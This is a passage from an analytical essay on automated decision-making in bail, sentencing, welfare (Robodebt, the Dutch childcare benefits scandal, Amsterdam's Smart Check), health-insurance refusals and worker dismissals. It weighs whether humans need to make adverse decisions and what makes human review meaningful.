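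Susienka doubts that human review would be enough, because she expects reviewers to be reluctant to overrule the machine. Albright's results partly support her, but Angelova and colleagues found that bail judges often overrode the algorithm and that most of them did it badly. If a defendant is in jail because a judge was upset by someone else's case, and the algorithm would have released him, he has reason to think that the recognition that comes with being judged by a person was not worth his freedom.

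Susienka concedes that people with a history of biased treatment may prefer an AI judge, and that society may sometimes have to accept the moral loss. She still wants a right to a human decision in some high-stakes cases, and leaves the choice of cases to public debate. The legal scholar Aziz Huq has criticised the general idea of a right to a human decision.

Her argument is more persuasive for sentencing than for bail. When a bail judge predicts worse than a program, some people are jailed needlessly and others become victims of crimes, so the value of respect has to outweigh these harms. In sentencing, there is often no agreed standard by which the program is more accurate, so insisting on a human judge sacrifices less. A court could also let a program estimate the risk, then require the judge to decide what follows from it and explain that decision to the defendant.

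### Judges who could be defendants

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human judges on grounds of democratic equality. They argue that those who judge should be liable to be judged in turn. A human judge lives under the criminal law she applies and could one day be the defendant. This gives judging a sense of "there but for the grace of God" and makes it a form of self-rule instead of rule by outsiders. A machine has no liberty to lose, and they conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it also has robot defendants.

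Their main example is the criminal jury, and the argument fits juries well because jurors are ordinary members of the public who return to ordinary life after the trial. It fits professional judges less well. A prosperous judge of 60 is unlikely to be tried for sleeping rough or carrying drugs. She could legally be a defendant, but may find that no easier to imagine than a juror would find being a judge. All the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study were liable to prosecution, and the better ones differed from the rest in what they noticed about defendants.

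Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that, however unlikely a judge is to be arrested, equal status requires that nobody in a democracy have power over others under rules that do not bind her. But legislators could meet that condition by writing a sentencing formula that would apply to themselves. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) makes a related objection in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. He accepts that human judges must be liable to judgement, but argues that this requirement serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. For instance, if the purpose is to stop judges from being callous towards people unlike themselves, auditors could test a program for such callousness.

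Imagining the reversal of roles can also lead to the opposite conclusion. Someone who thinks she might be arrested could reasonably ask which system would be less likely to jail her needlessly. For bail, the New York evidence suggests that it might be the program. This evidence would not change Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's view, because their argument is one of principle, meant to hold even if machines become better in every practical respect. A defendant has less reason to ignore the evidence, since she is the one who would go to jail.

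In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody can automate it even in principle. The experiments with language models show that particular models rarely departed from the law out of sympathy. Different training might change that, so the experiments do not prove that mercy is impossible to automate.

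A stronger reason to think mercy is hard to automate is that it seems to require someone who could have insisted on the full punishment and chose not to. Suppose a program takes a year off the sentence of every offender who is the only carer of a young child. Any such offender can then demand the reduction as a right, and the court is no longer being merciful when it grants it.

But a parent facing prison may well prefer the guaranteed year to the chance of a kind judge. The discretion that lets a judge be merciful also lets her favour defendants who look or speak like her own children. Virginia's judges were regularly more lenient with young defendants, and legislators could make this leniency a rule for all of them. Discretion would still matter for offenders whose circumstances no legislator thought of, as long as the judge has time to hear about them.

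## Welfare benefits: rules, discretion and errors at scale

A welfare agency makes a huge number of payments under detailed rules set by legislators. Under a typical rule, a claimant receives a fixed sum each fortnight, can earn a little without losing any of it, and then loses a set number of cents for each further dollar she earns. Legislators have already decided how much an unemployed person should have to live on, so applying the rule is mostly arithmetic, which a program does faster than a clerk and with fewer errors.

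When the records disagree, officials need to do more than arithmetic. A claimant whose declared income is lower than her employer's figure may have lied or misread a form, or the employer may be wrong. If she does owe money, someone has to decide whether she can repay it without losing her home, and whether an illness excuses her for answering late. Like sentencing, these judgements about a person involve blame and sometimes mercy. A criminal court holds a hearing before it sentences anyone, but a benefits agency may have hundreds of thousands of discrepancies and few staff to look into them, so it has a strong incentive to settle them by calculation alone.

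### Robodebt and income averaging

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments. Its central step was simple division, and the scheme did not use machine learning.

The department had long compared what claimants declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. Each year officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious discrepancies, according to the royal commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). An officer would read the file, contact the claimant and, if necessary, ask her employers exactly what they had paid her and when. For Robodebt, the department identified 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At the old rate, reviewing them would have taken about 43 years, and the government's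 expected savings depended on using hardly any staff.

The program therefore prompted the claimant to explain the discrepancy online. If she did not reply, or her reply did not explain it, the program spread the employer's total evenly over the period of employment the employer had reported, which could be the whole financial year. But the law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

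Suppose someone earns A$2,600 a fortnight for 10 fortnights, then loses her job and draws benefits for the other 16, earning nothing. Averaging her annual income of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights assigns A$1,000 to each. Suppose also that the benefit, invented for this example, is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100.

| Each fortnight on benefits | Actual income | Averaged income |
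|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | A$100 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

The false debt comes to A$7,200 over 16 fortnights. The claimant has been honest and the employer's figure is correct. The two records differ only because she had no reason to declare wages to the department before she claimed benefits.

Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal jobs. An expert who reported to the royal commission pointed out in The Conversation that students are especially exposed to errors, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. If a student worked full-time until her course began halfway through the tax year, averaging would make it appear that she had earned wages while studying.

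The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Previously, officers had to prove that a debt existed, but now claimants had to disprove it, sometimes for a period five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had gone out of business. Officials left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Some claimants had moved since they last drew benefits, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. Those who logged on and confirmed their annual income could also incur a debt, because nobody warned them that the program would average it.

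The department also added a penalty of 10%, which would be A$720 in the example. To justify the penalty, someone had to conclude that the claimant had broken the law by failing to report a change in her income, but nobody made that judgement about her conduct. Later internal advice seems to have been based on the assumption that if averaging produced a debt, the claimant must have failed to report something.

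### The cost of Robodebt and who was responsible

Estimates of Robodebt's scale differ partly because some count the money claimed and others the money recovered. According to the Australian Greens party's *Robodebt*, the department claimed A$1.7 billion from 453,000 people and sent 20,000 notices a week at the peak in 2017. The New Daily (2023) reports that the department wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million, bringing total redress to about A$2.4 billion, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. Mothers told the royal commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

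The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be lawful. The next year's proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary. The commission found that officials later used dishonesty and collusion to conceal the legal problem. It also heard evidence that welfare fraud, which politicians had used to justify the crackdown, was minuscule.

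Investigators could identify the people who made the important choices, so this was not a responsibility gap. Australia's anti-corruption commission, the NACC (2026), examined six people and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials during the preparation of the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. But the NACC did not refer either for prosecution, because key admissions they had made to it were not admissible in a criminal court.

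Automation was only part of the cause. In 2015 staff ran a manual version of the program that used the same tax data to raise a debt when a claimant did not respond, so a person could presumably have produced the same false debts. Automation mainly increased the number of people affected, because it applied one mistake to hundreds of thousands of people, while an officer who misunderstood the law could harm only the claimants whose files she handled.

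That uniformity also made the mistake easier to correct once the government admitted it. The department could find the debts that relied on averaging and cancel them together, which would have been impossible if a thousand officers had each misjudged claimants in their own way.

Human review did not stop the scheme either. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued even though a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous individual appeals. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed.

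The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, a clear way to have them reviewed, plain-language explanations, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could check them. It also proposed a body to audit such systems, and told the agency to consider each person's circumstances before trying to recover a debt. It did not recommend that a person make every decision about a debt. The Australian Government accepted the recommendations, some only in principle. Independent member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

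### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials did look at the cases a program selected. The Dutch state reimburses part of what working or studying parents pay for childcare, up to 96% for those on low incomes and 33.3% for those on high ones. It pays in advance, works out the exact entitlement later, and reclaims any overpayment.

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities introduced a risk classification model to estimate how likely an application was to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it worked. Its designers compared past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, and chose several dozen risk factors. Each factor that applied to an application added points to its risk score. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, so people without it received higher scores. The model also adjusted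 itself over time. If officials had looked harder for mistakes among foreign applicants, they would have found more of them, and the model could have adjusted as if foreigners made more mistakes.

The system automatically approved applications with low scores. Applications with the highest scores went to an official for manual review, and the authorities suspended the family's payments during the review. The official did not know why the score was high, but could label the parent a fraudster even for the smallest error.

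The authorities then applied a recovery rule that people had written. If a parent had not signed the childcare contract, or had paid her share of the costs late or not in full, the authorities could reclaim everything they had paid her. Suppose childcare costs €12,500 a year and a low-income family receives 96% of it, or €12,000. The family should pay the other €500 but pays only €400. It would owe €96 under a proportionate rule, which is 96% of the €100 shortfall, but it owes €12,000 under the all-or-nothing rule. A rich family that made the same mistake would owe about €4,200, because it had received less.

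A second rule made repayment harder. If the authorities had labelled a parent a fraudster and she owed more than €3,000, they assumed without checking that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and she lost the right to pay in instalments. They used this threshold only to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster. They were judging a parent's state of mind by the size of her debt, and under the all-or-nothing rule a trivial error could produce a large debt.

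Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and some lost their homes. A parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the government resigned in January 2021. By the middle of that year, 42,000 people had come forward as victims.

The model and the recovery rule caused separate kinds of harm. The model subjected people without Dutch citizenship to more investigations and suspended payments, and a proportionate rule would not have prevented that. The rule would still have ruined many families if the authorities had picked them at random. Amnesty International, whose report focuses on the model, acknowledges that the model was only one part of the scandal.

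Officials also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Some officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". A law that excluded the model but left these officials in charge would not have protected the families.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

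Amsterdam knew about these dangers when it developed Smart Check, a model for finding welfare applications that deserved investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a higher share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analysed the code and results, which the city handed over on request.

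Smart Check took over only the first screening. It scored each application and flagged those above 0.56. It did not reject anyone, but an investigator could ask a flagged applicant for bank statements, summon her to a meeting or visit her home. The model used 15 features, none of which explicitly described gender or racial background, though some could stand in for them. The designers chose a type of model that people can inspect, to avoid a black box like the Dutch tax authorities' system.

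The model was trained on data from past investigations. Caseworkers had judged more than half of those applications worth investigating, but in the ordinary process they flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the labels were open to interpretation. The model was therefore learning to reproduce caseworkers' judgements, including any prejudiced ones, from a group very unlike the people it would screen.

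To test for bias, the city had to choose between conflicting measures of fairness, as with COMPAS. It decided to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because an investigation without cause does harm and the city wanted that burden to fall evenly. Its first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, but a larger share of its flags were wrong for Dutch applicants (39.6%) than for non-Dutch ones (33.3%). Choosing between these measures was a moral decision, and the city deserves some credit for making it explicitly.

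The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Caseworkers had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and seemed to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones.

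Engineers tried to correct bias in the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones among applications that had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among those that had not. This removed nearly all the difference between the two groups in the share wrongly flagged. But the model's existing bias against full-time parents, which nobody had tried to correct, grew worse.

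Amsterdam said in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic, and that it was better than staff at choosing cases. The city used it on all incoming applications from June to August 2023, this time with real consequences. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, which were barely more likely to find something. In late November the city announced it was shelving the project.

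Part of the failure is easy to explain, because a model trained mostly on suspicious cases will give high scores to too many ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the threshold to compensate. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The precise figures are somewhat uncertain because the pilot lasted only three months and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

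The city was right to stop a system that was missing its targets, but the pilot does not prove that caseworkers are fairer. The model had replaced them completely during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two. It could have let caseworkers screen a random half of the applications and then compared the errors in each half. Without such a test, the city went from the model's measured bias back to the caseworkers' bias, which it had measured less recently and had not tried to correct. Such systems are still disputed, and in May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times.

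### The argument from individual justice

Even a fair and accurate model would face the objection that it cannot provide individual justice, which means deciding each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Reuben Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgement can meaningfully provide it. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) similarly contrasts the law's careful attention to the individual with a predictive algorithm's reliance on facts about populations.

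People who write rules can only provide for circumstances they have thought of, and others will arise. Suppose claimants who miss an appointment lose two weeks' benefit unless they were in hospital or at a funeral. One claimant missed hers because an ambulance had taken her neighbour away and she stayed with the neighbour's small children. The people who wrote the rule would surely have excused her if they had thought of this. A program that checks only for hospital stays and funerals will stop her money. An official who hears what happened can see that the rule is meant to penalise people who don't bother to come, and that she is not one of them.

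Rule-makers could add neighbours' emergencies to the list of accepted excuses. That would help the next claimant in this position, but not one whose excuse nobody has foreseen. More data would not fully solve the problem, because the relevant fact may not appear in any earlier case. So if unforeseen facts can change what someone is due, a person who can notice them and depart from the rule should decide.

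The official, like a bail judge, relies on what she knows about other people, but this only helps her establish whether the story about the neighbour is true. She still has to decide whether looking after the children is a good enough reason, and the number of earlier claimants who did the same does not settle that.

A more serious objection is that a language model can read a claimant's letter, so its designers need not list every excuse in advance. That weakens the claim that only a person could notice an unusual fact. But identifying the fact is not enough if the model then applies the rule as rigidly as the models in Katz and Zamir's experiments did. Someone could instruct a model to make exceptions, but that person would then be deciding for every claimant how readily to make them.

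The Dutch scandal is a harder test, because people reviewed the suspicious applications one by one and the families still did not get individual justice. An official could see that the only problem was a missing signature, but under the recovery rule that was enough to reclaim everything. The Council of State, the court of last resort in these cases, accepted the strict reading of the law until October 2019, so for years appeals usually failed. The authorities also had to show that their fraud detection paid for itself, which gave them a reason to recover as much as possible.

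Binns could reply that things went wrong precisely because the officials were not really exercising individual judgement. That seems right, but it limits what the argument can support. Human judgement may be necessary for individual justice, but an official adds little if she cannot depart from the rule or does not know why the case is in front of her. A welfare law would have to give her the facts, the authority to make an exception and enough time to use it.

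### Discretion and its inconsistency

Giving officials that authority brings back the unequal treatment that rules were meant to prevent. Suppose 1,000 claimants miss an appointment, and 50 have a good excuse that the rule does not mention. A program that applies the rule strictly penalises all 1,000, including those 50. Officials with discretion might recognise 40 of the good excuses, but also let off 95 of the other 950 claimants, perhaps because those 95 told a better story. Unjust penalties fall from 50 to 10, but 855 people without a good excuse are penalised while 95 others in the same position are not.

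Many people would accept that exchange if the 95 were a random group, but they would be less likely to if most of the 95 spoke the official's first language. Human screening can be uneven even when nobody intends it, as it was among Amsterdam's caseworkers, and the city discovered this only because it was testing a replacement. A claimant who loses her benefit under a strict rule at least knows that everyone else in her position did too.

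Discretion to punish is more dangerous than discretion to excuse. Dutch officials could call someone a fraudster over any error, and some were plainly prejudiced. If officials may only reduce a debt or penalty that the rule imposes, they can't leave a claimant worse off than the rule would. She might still object that they excused someone else and not her, but refusing every excuse would hurt people with good ones without helping her.

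Agencies can also make discretion more consistent by recording each exception and the reason for it. Auditors can then check whether officials favour some groups, and legislators can write common excuses into the rule. Keeping these records takes staff time, which Robodebt's designers were trying to save. It also does not help people who never respond, because officials cannot excuse a claimant without knowing what happened. In the Robodebt pilots, about 60% of people made no contact. To treat them fairly, the department would have had to make its own enquiries, as its officers did when they asked employers for the actual pay records.

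## Refusing medical cover and dismissing workers: laws that reserve the adverse decision

An organisation without the staff to review every case can still have a person review the cases it is about to decide against someone. Several American states now require this of health insurers, and from July 2027 California will require a version of it from employers. These laws divide decisions between people and programs by outcome. A program may approve an operation, but only a clinician may refuse it, even though both decisions are judgements about the patient's needs. Employers may use a program to rate a worker, but a person must take responsibility for dismissing her.

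### Who may refuse treatment

Prior authorisation is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. The doctor sends a request with the diagnosis and records. The insurer checks whether the policy covers the treatment and whether it is medically necessary, which roughly means that accepted clinical standards support it for the patient's condition. The insurer then approves the request, asks for more information or refuses, and the patient can appeal a refusal. Insurers make similar checks during long stays in nursing facilities, to decide whether to keep paying, and when they receive the bill after treatment.

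Since January 2025, California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has prohibited health insurers from letting an algorithm deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Any tool the insurer uses must take account of the patient's own records and may not rely solely on data about a group. The ban on algorithmic decisions doesn't mention approvals, though the rule on who determines medical necessity may cover them too.

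Other states use stricter or looser wording. Since September 2025, Texas has forbidden the use of an automated system to make an adverse decision, even partly. Nebraska only forbids making AI the sole basis for one. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent judgement, whether or not AI was involved. The difference between "partly" and "solely" is large in practice. If a doctor spends five seconds agreeing with a program, an insurer can claim that the program was not the sole basis for the refusal, but could hardly deny that it was part of the basis.

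California has since applied a similar rule to hospitals and clinics. A 2026 law, AB 1979, bars them from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older Americans receive government-funded cover. The best-known dispute about an algorithm and medical cover concerns these plans. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) reports that Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in a fall and that his doctor recommended physical therapy. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, later stopped paying for his care. His estate and several other families are suing, and allege that the company used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors. Some plaintiffs had to pay up to $70,000 themselves,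 according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

nH Predict uses the records of similar patients to estimate how long someone will stay in a nursing facility and what help she will need afterwards. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes an arrangement very like the one the state laws demand. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, may approve care but not refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 physicians, who decide each one individually and, the company maintains, without relying on nH Predict.

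The families say that the company pressured its staff to follow the program. According to the Star Tribune, the original complaint alleged that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the projections. The health news site STAT reported that managers had set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the days the program projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to a coordinator's average and not to each patient, she could give one patient an extra week only by taking days from others.

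Even on the company's account, the prediction can affect a patient whose doctor never sees it. Coordinators use nH Predict to help them choose the date of the next review, although UnitedHealth Group says the final choice depends on their clinical judgement. If two patients both stop meeting the criteria for cover on day 14, but the program predicted 14 days for one and 21 for the other, the coordinator may review them a week apart. Even if the doctors decided both reviews correctly, the insurer would then have paid for an extra week for only one patient.

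In their complaint, the families also allege an error rate of 90%, based on the share of appealed refusals that the insurer or a judge reversed. This is not the share of all refusals that were wrong, and patients are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. If an insurer refuses 1,000 people and nine of the ten who appeal succeed, the reversals are good evidence of nine mistakes but very little evidence about the 990 who did not appeal.

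A US Senate investigation found in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled since 2019, when the insurer began using the nH Predict program and had naviHealth, the company that runs it, take over managing these claims. This supports the families' suspicion, but the change in management could account for some of the rise.

UnitedHealthcare's policy documents told members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The surviving claims are that the company broke this promise, which is a narrower question than whether the refusals were right. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to disclose how it developed nH Predict, what savings it projected when it bought naviHealth, and how it evaluated and paid the relevant staff (*Order*, 2026). The court did not require the company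 to disclose the source code, and did not rule on whether nH Predict decides cover. The law firm ArentFox Schiff notes in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* that the public will not see the disclosed documents.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies the allegations and points out that the court has not certified the case as a class action. The families have until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) scheduled the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027, but that date may change.

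### Medicare's own use of AI

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has required prior authorisation for very few services. In January 2026 it began a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to help screen requests for services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Software can help approve a request, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one. Doctors may resubmit a request, or treat the patient without authorisation and have the claim reviewed before payment.

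Medicare pays these companies a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for measures of quality. The clinician who must check each refusal therefore works for a company that can earn more when she refuses. Requiring her to be qualified does not remove this conflict. How much the conflict matters depends largely on how closely Medicare audits her refusals and how much of the payment the company can lose on the quality measures.

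### Reviewers in name only

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how doctors at the insurer Cigna refused claims. A program called PxDx compared the code for each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. Doctors then signed off on refusing the mismatches in batches. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

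Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for common, inexpensive treatments, that it simply matched codes and did not use AI, and that, because the review happened after treatment, nobody was denied care. This reply has some force, since a doctor may learn nothing useful from the rest of the file if a policy plainly excludes a test for a particular diagnosis. But the patient can still be billed, and a doctor's signature suggests that a doctor has considered her case. If mismatched codes were reason enough to refuse claims, Cigna could have told patients that a program had refused theirs.

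Reviewers with more time can still let mistakes through because of automation bias. In an experiment published in 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students with an automated aid missed about 41% of the events that the aid failed to flag, while students without one missed about 3%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though they could see the correct readings.

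Students at an unfamiliar task may not behave like experienced professionals, and Angelova and colleagues found that bail judges often overrode an algorithm, usually for the worse. Unlike those judges, though, many company reviewers may have a target for agreeing with the algorithm. Automation bias also needs a different remedy from the problem at Cigna. Training might help a doctor who trusts a program too much, but not one whose employer expects her to sign 50 refusals at once.

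### Dismissing workers

ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) cites an OECD survey in which 90% of the American managers polled said they had at least one automated management tool in place.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered what counts as human involvement in a decision, in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, allows companies to make seriously harmful decisions by solely automated means only in limited circumstances. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. It argued that these decisions were not solely automated because staff had reviewed the flags.

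The court found that Uber had not shown the review to be more than symbolic. Uber had not established what its reviewers contributed to the decisions or what qualifications and knowledge they had, and the reviewers had not spoken to the drivers. Because the finding is based on what Uber failed to prove, it does not establish that staff approved every flag without thinking. It still seems right to expect the proof from Uber, since drivers have no way of knowing how the review was done.

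California's No Robo Bosses Act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars private and public employers from relying solely on a score, classification or recommendation from a statistical or AI system when they discipline or dismiss an employee. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Act on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

If an employer relies primarily on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files, work samples or witness interviews. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer cannot corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the result, and must provide a contact person. On request, it must describe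 the data about the employee that the system used. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500. Unions can waive the law in a collective agreement that includes other protections, and some federal aviation and defence work is exempt.

The statute lets a manager corroborate an output with the same data that produced it, which is a serious weakness. If a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a packer because she scanned 30% fewer parcels this month, a manager who checks the log will see the same drop. If the cause was a faulty scanner, he won't find out unless he asks her, and the statute doesn't require him to.

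The statute also does not define "primarily", as the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out. An employer that considers the score one factor among several need not send the notice, so the employee may never learn that there was a score. If a case reaches a hearing and the employee's side shows that the employer used such a system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied. This burden of proof helps the employee, but only if she or an official suspects that a system was involved.

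Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting to making businesses send notices about "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). That bill also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Legislators then removed "deactivation", the usual term for closing a gig worker's account, and an express right for workers to sue for damages, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. The Californian law would probably not protect drivers like those who won in Amsterdam if they were independent contractors.

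### Conditions for a real review

A reviewer needs enough time to consider the case, information beyond the machine's conclusion, the authority to overrule it, and confidence that she will not lose pay or her job for doing so. California's two laws deal mainly with information and authority.

| Condition | SB 1120: medical cover | SB 947: discipline and dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Time | No minimum | No minimum |
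| Information | Treating doctor's recommendation, patient's history and circumstances | Data behind the output, or other evidence |
| Authority to depart | A clinician makes the decision | The employer may not use an output the reviewer rejects |
| No penalty for departing | Not in the AI provisions | No express protection for reviewers |

Legislators could set a minimum review time, but any single figure would be too long for a duplicate bill and too short for a complicated illness. It would be more useful for an auditor to compare records of how long reviewers spend on cases, how often they disagree with the program and how often their decisions are reversed on appeal. A low rate of disagreement proves little by itself, because reviewers would also rarely disagree with a very good program. The auditor could therefore add invented cases with known mistakes to the queue and count how many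 the reviewers catch, much as airports add images of weapons to baggage scans.

### The argument from contestability

One argument for having a person make the refusal, even if a program would refuse the same people, is that people should be able to contest a decision that goes against them. The decision may depend on a mistake, and the person it affects is often the one who can point it out. She needs to know the reason for the decision and to give her answer to someone who understands it and can change the decision. The packer could tell a manager that her scanner was faulty, but a program with no input for faulty equipment would recommend her dismissal however good her explanation was. On this view, a person who can give reasons and change his mind should make the decisions that people most need to contest.

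This differs from the argument from individual justice, which is about whether the decision fits the merits of the case. A patient can have an interest in questioning a refusal even if the refusal is correct.

In *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, Rubel, Castro and Pham use the case of Mikhail Arroyo to explain why the reasons matter so much. An accident in 2015 left Arroyo unable to speak, walk or care for himself, and his mother wanted him to move into her flat. He had no convictions, but a tenant-screening program reported a disqualifying criminal record without showing the building's manager what was in it. The manager turned him down without those details, and could not have told his mother why if she had asked.

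Rubel and colleagues argue that keeping people uninformed wrongs them, beyond any loss of a home or job, because they need information to act on their own values and to understand their situation. They accept that other considerations can sometimes outweigh this claim. Arroyo's case fits their argument, but it counts against the view that a human decision-maker is enough, because a human made this decision and his mother still had no way to contest it.

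Giving people the reasons for a decision is not enough either. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost a chance of a job with the Red Cross because a background check confused her with a woman of the same name in Illinois who faced a drugs charge. She knew exactly what was wrong, but the company that supplied the report said it could not alter its sources.

The best reply to the argument is that a program could make the refusal as long as it provides reasons and a person hears any appeal. People would then review only disputed cases. This seems adequate for a small bill after treatment, if appealing is easy. It is much less adequate for a frail patient whose cover stops tomorrow, because she may be too ill to appeal and may have to leave the facility or pay before anyone hears her case. The program's mistakes would also be most likely to go uncorrected for the people least able to appeal.

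A language model can process objections at any hour and revise its answer, which weakens the claim that only a person can respond to reasons. But the company that deploys the model decides whether the revised answer counts, and that answer does little for a patient if the model has no authority to restore her cover. The argument therefore supports having a decision-maker with authority consider the objection before a serious loss takes effect. It gives less support to requiring that the decision-maker always be human.

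### Is a refusal worse than an approval?

Letting programs approve requests while reserving refusals for people has practical advantages. Patients rarely want to contest an approval, and a quick one gets them treated sooner. Doctors with 50 hours to review 1,000 requests can spend three minutes on each, but if a program approves the 900 that plainly meet the criteria, they can spend 30 minutes on each of the other 100. Finally, an insurer saves money by refusing, at least in the short term, so making refusals slower and more expensive partly offsets its incentive to refuse too often.

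A wrongful approval can also do harm. An unnecessary operation carries risks for the patient, and other people pay for it through premiums or taxes. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, which is hard to explain by patients' needs. An employer that keeps a dangerous driver puts passengers at risk. Reserving only the adverse decision for humans is reasonable where a wrongful refusal harms one person much more than a wrongful approval harms everyone else, and where someone can recover the money or reverse the approval later, but it is a poor rule for approving risky operations.

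The rule fails when people compete for the same thing. A program that offers a liver to one patient passes over everyone else on the list. If a company has to cut one of two jobs, keeping one worker means dismissing the other. In these cases, letting a program make only the favourable decisions would let it make the unfavourable ones too.

A program that can only approve cases still determines which cases people will scrutinise. If one group can satisfy the approval rule more easily, the program can disadvantage another group without refusing anybody. In the Dutch childcare benefits system, extra scrutiny fell more heavily on people without Dutch citizenship.

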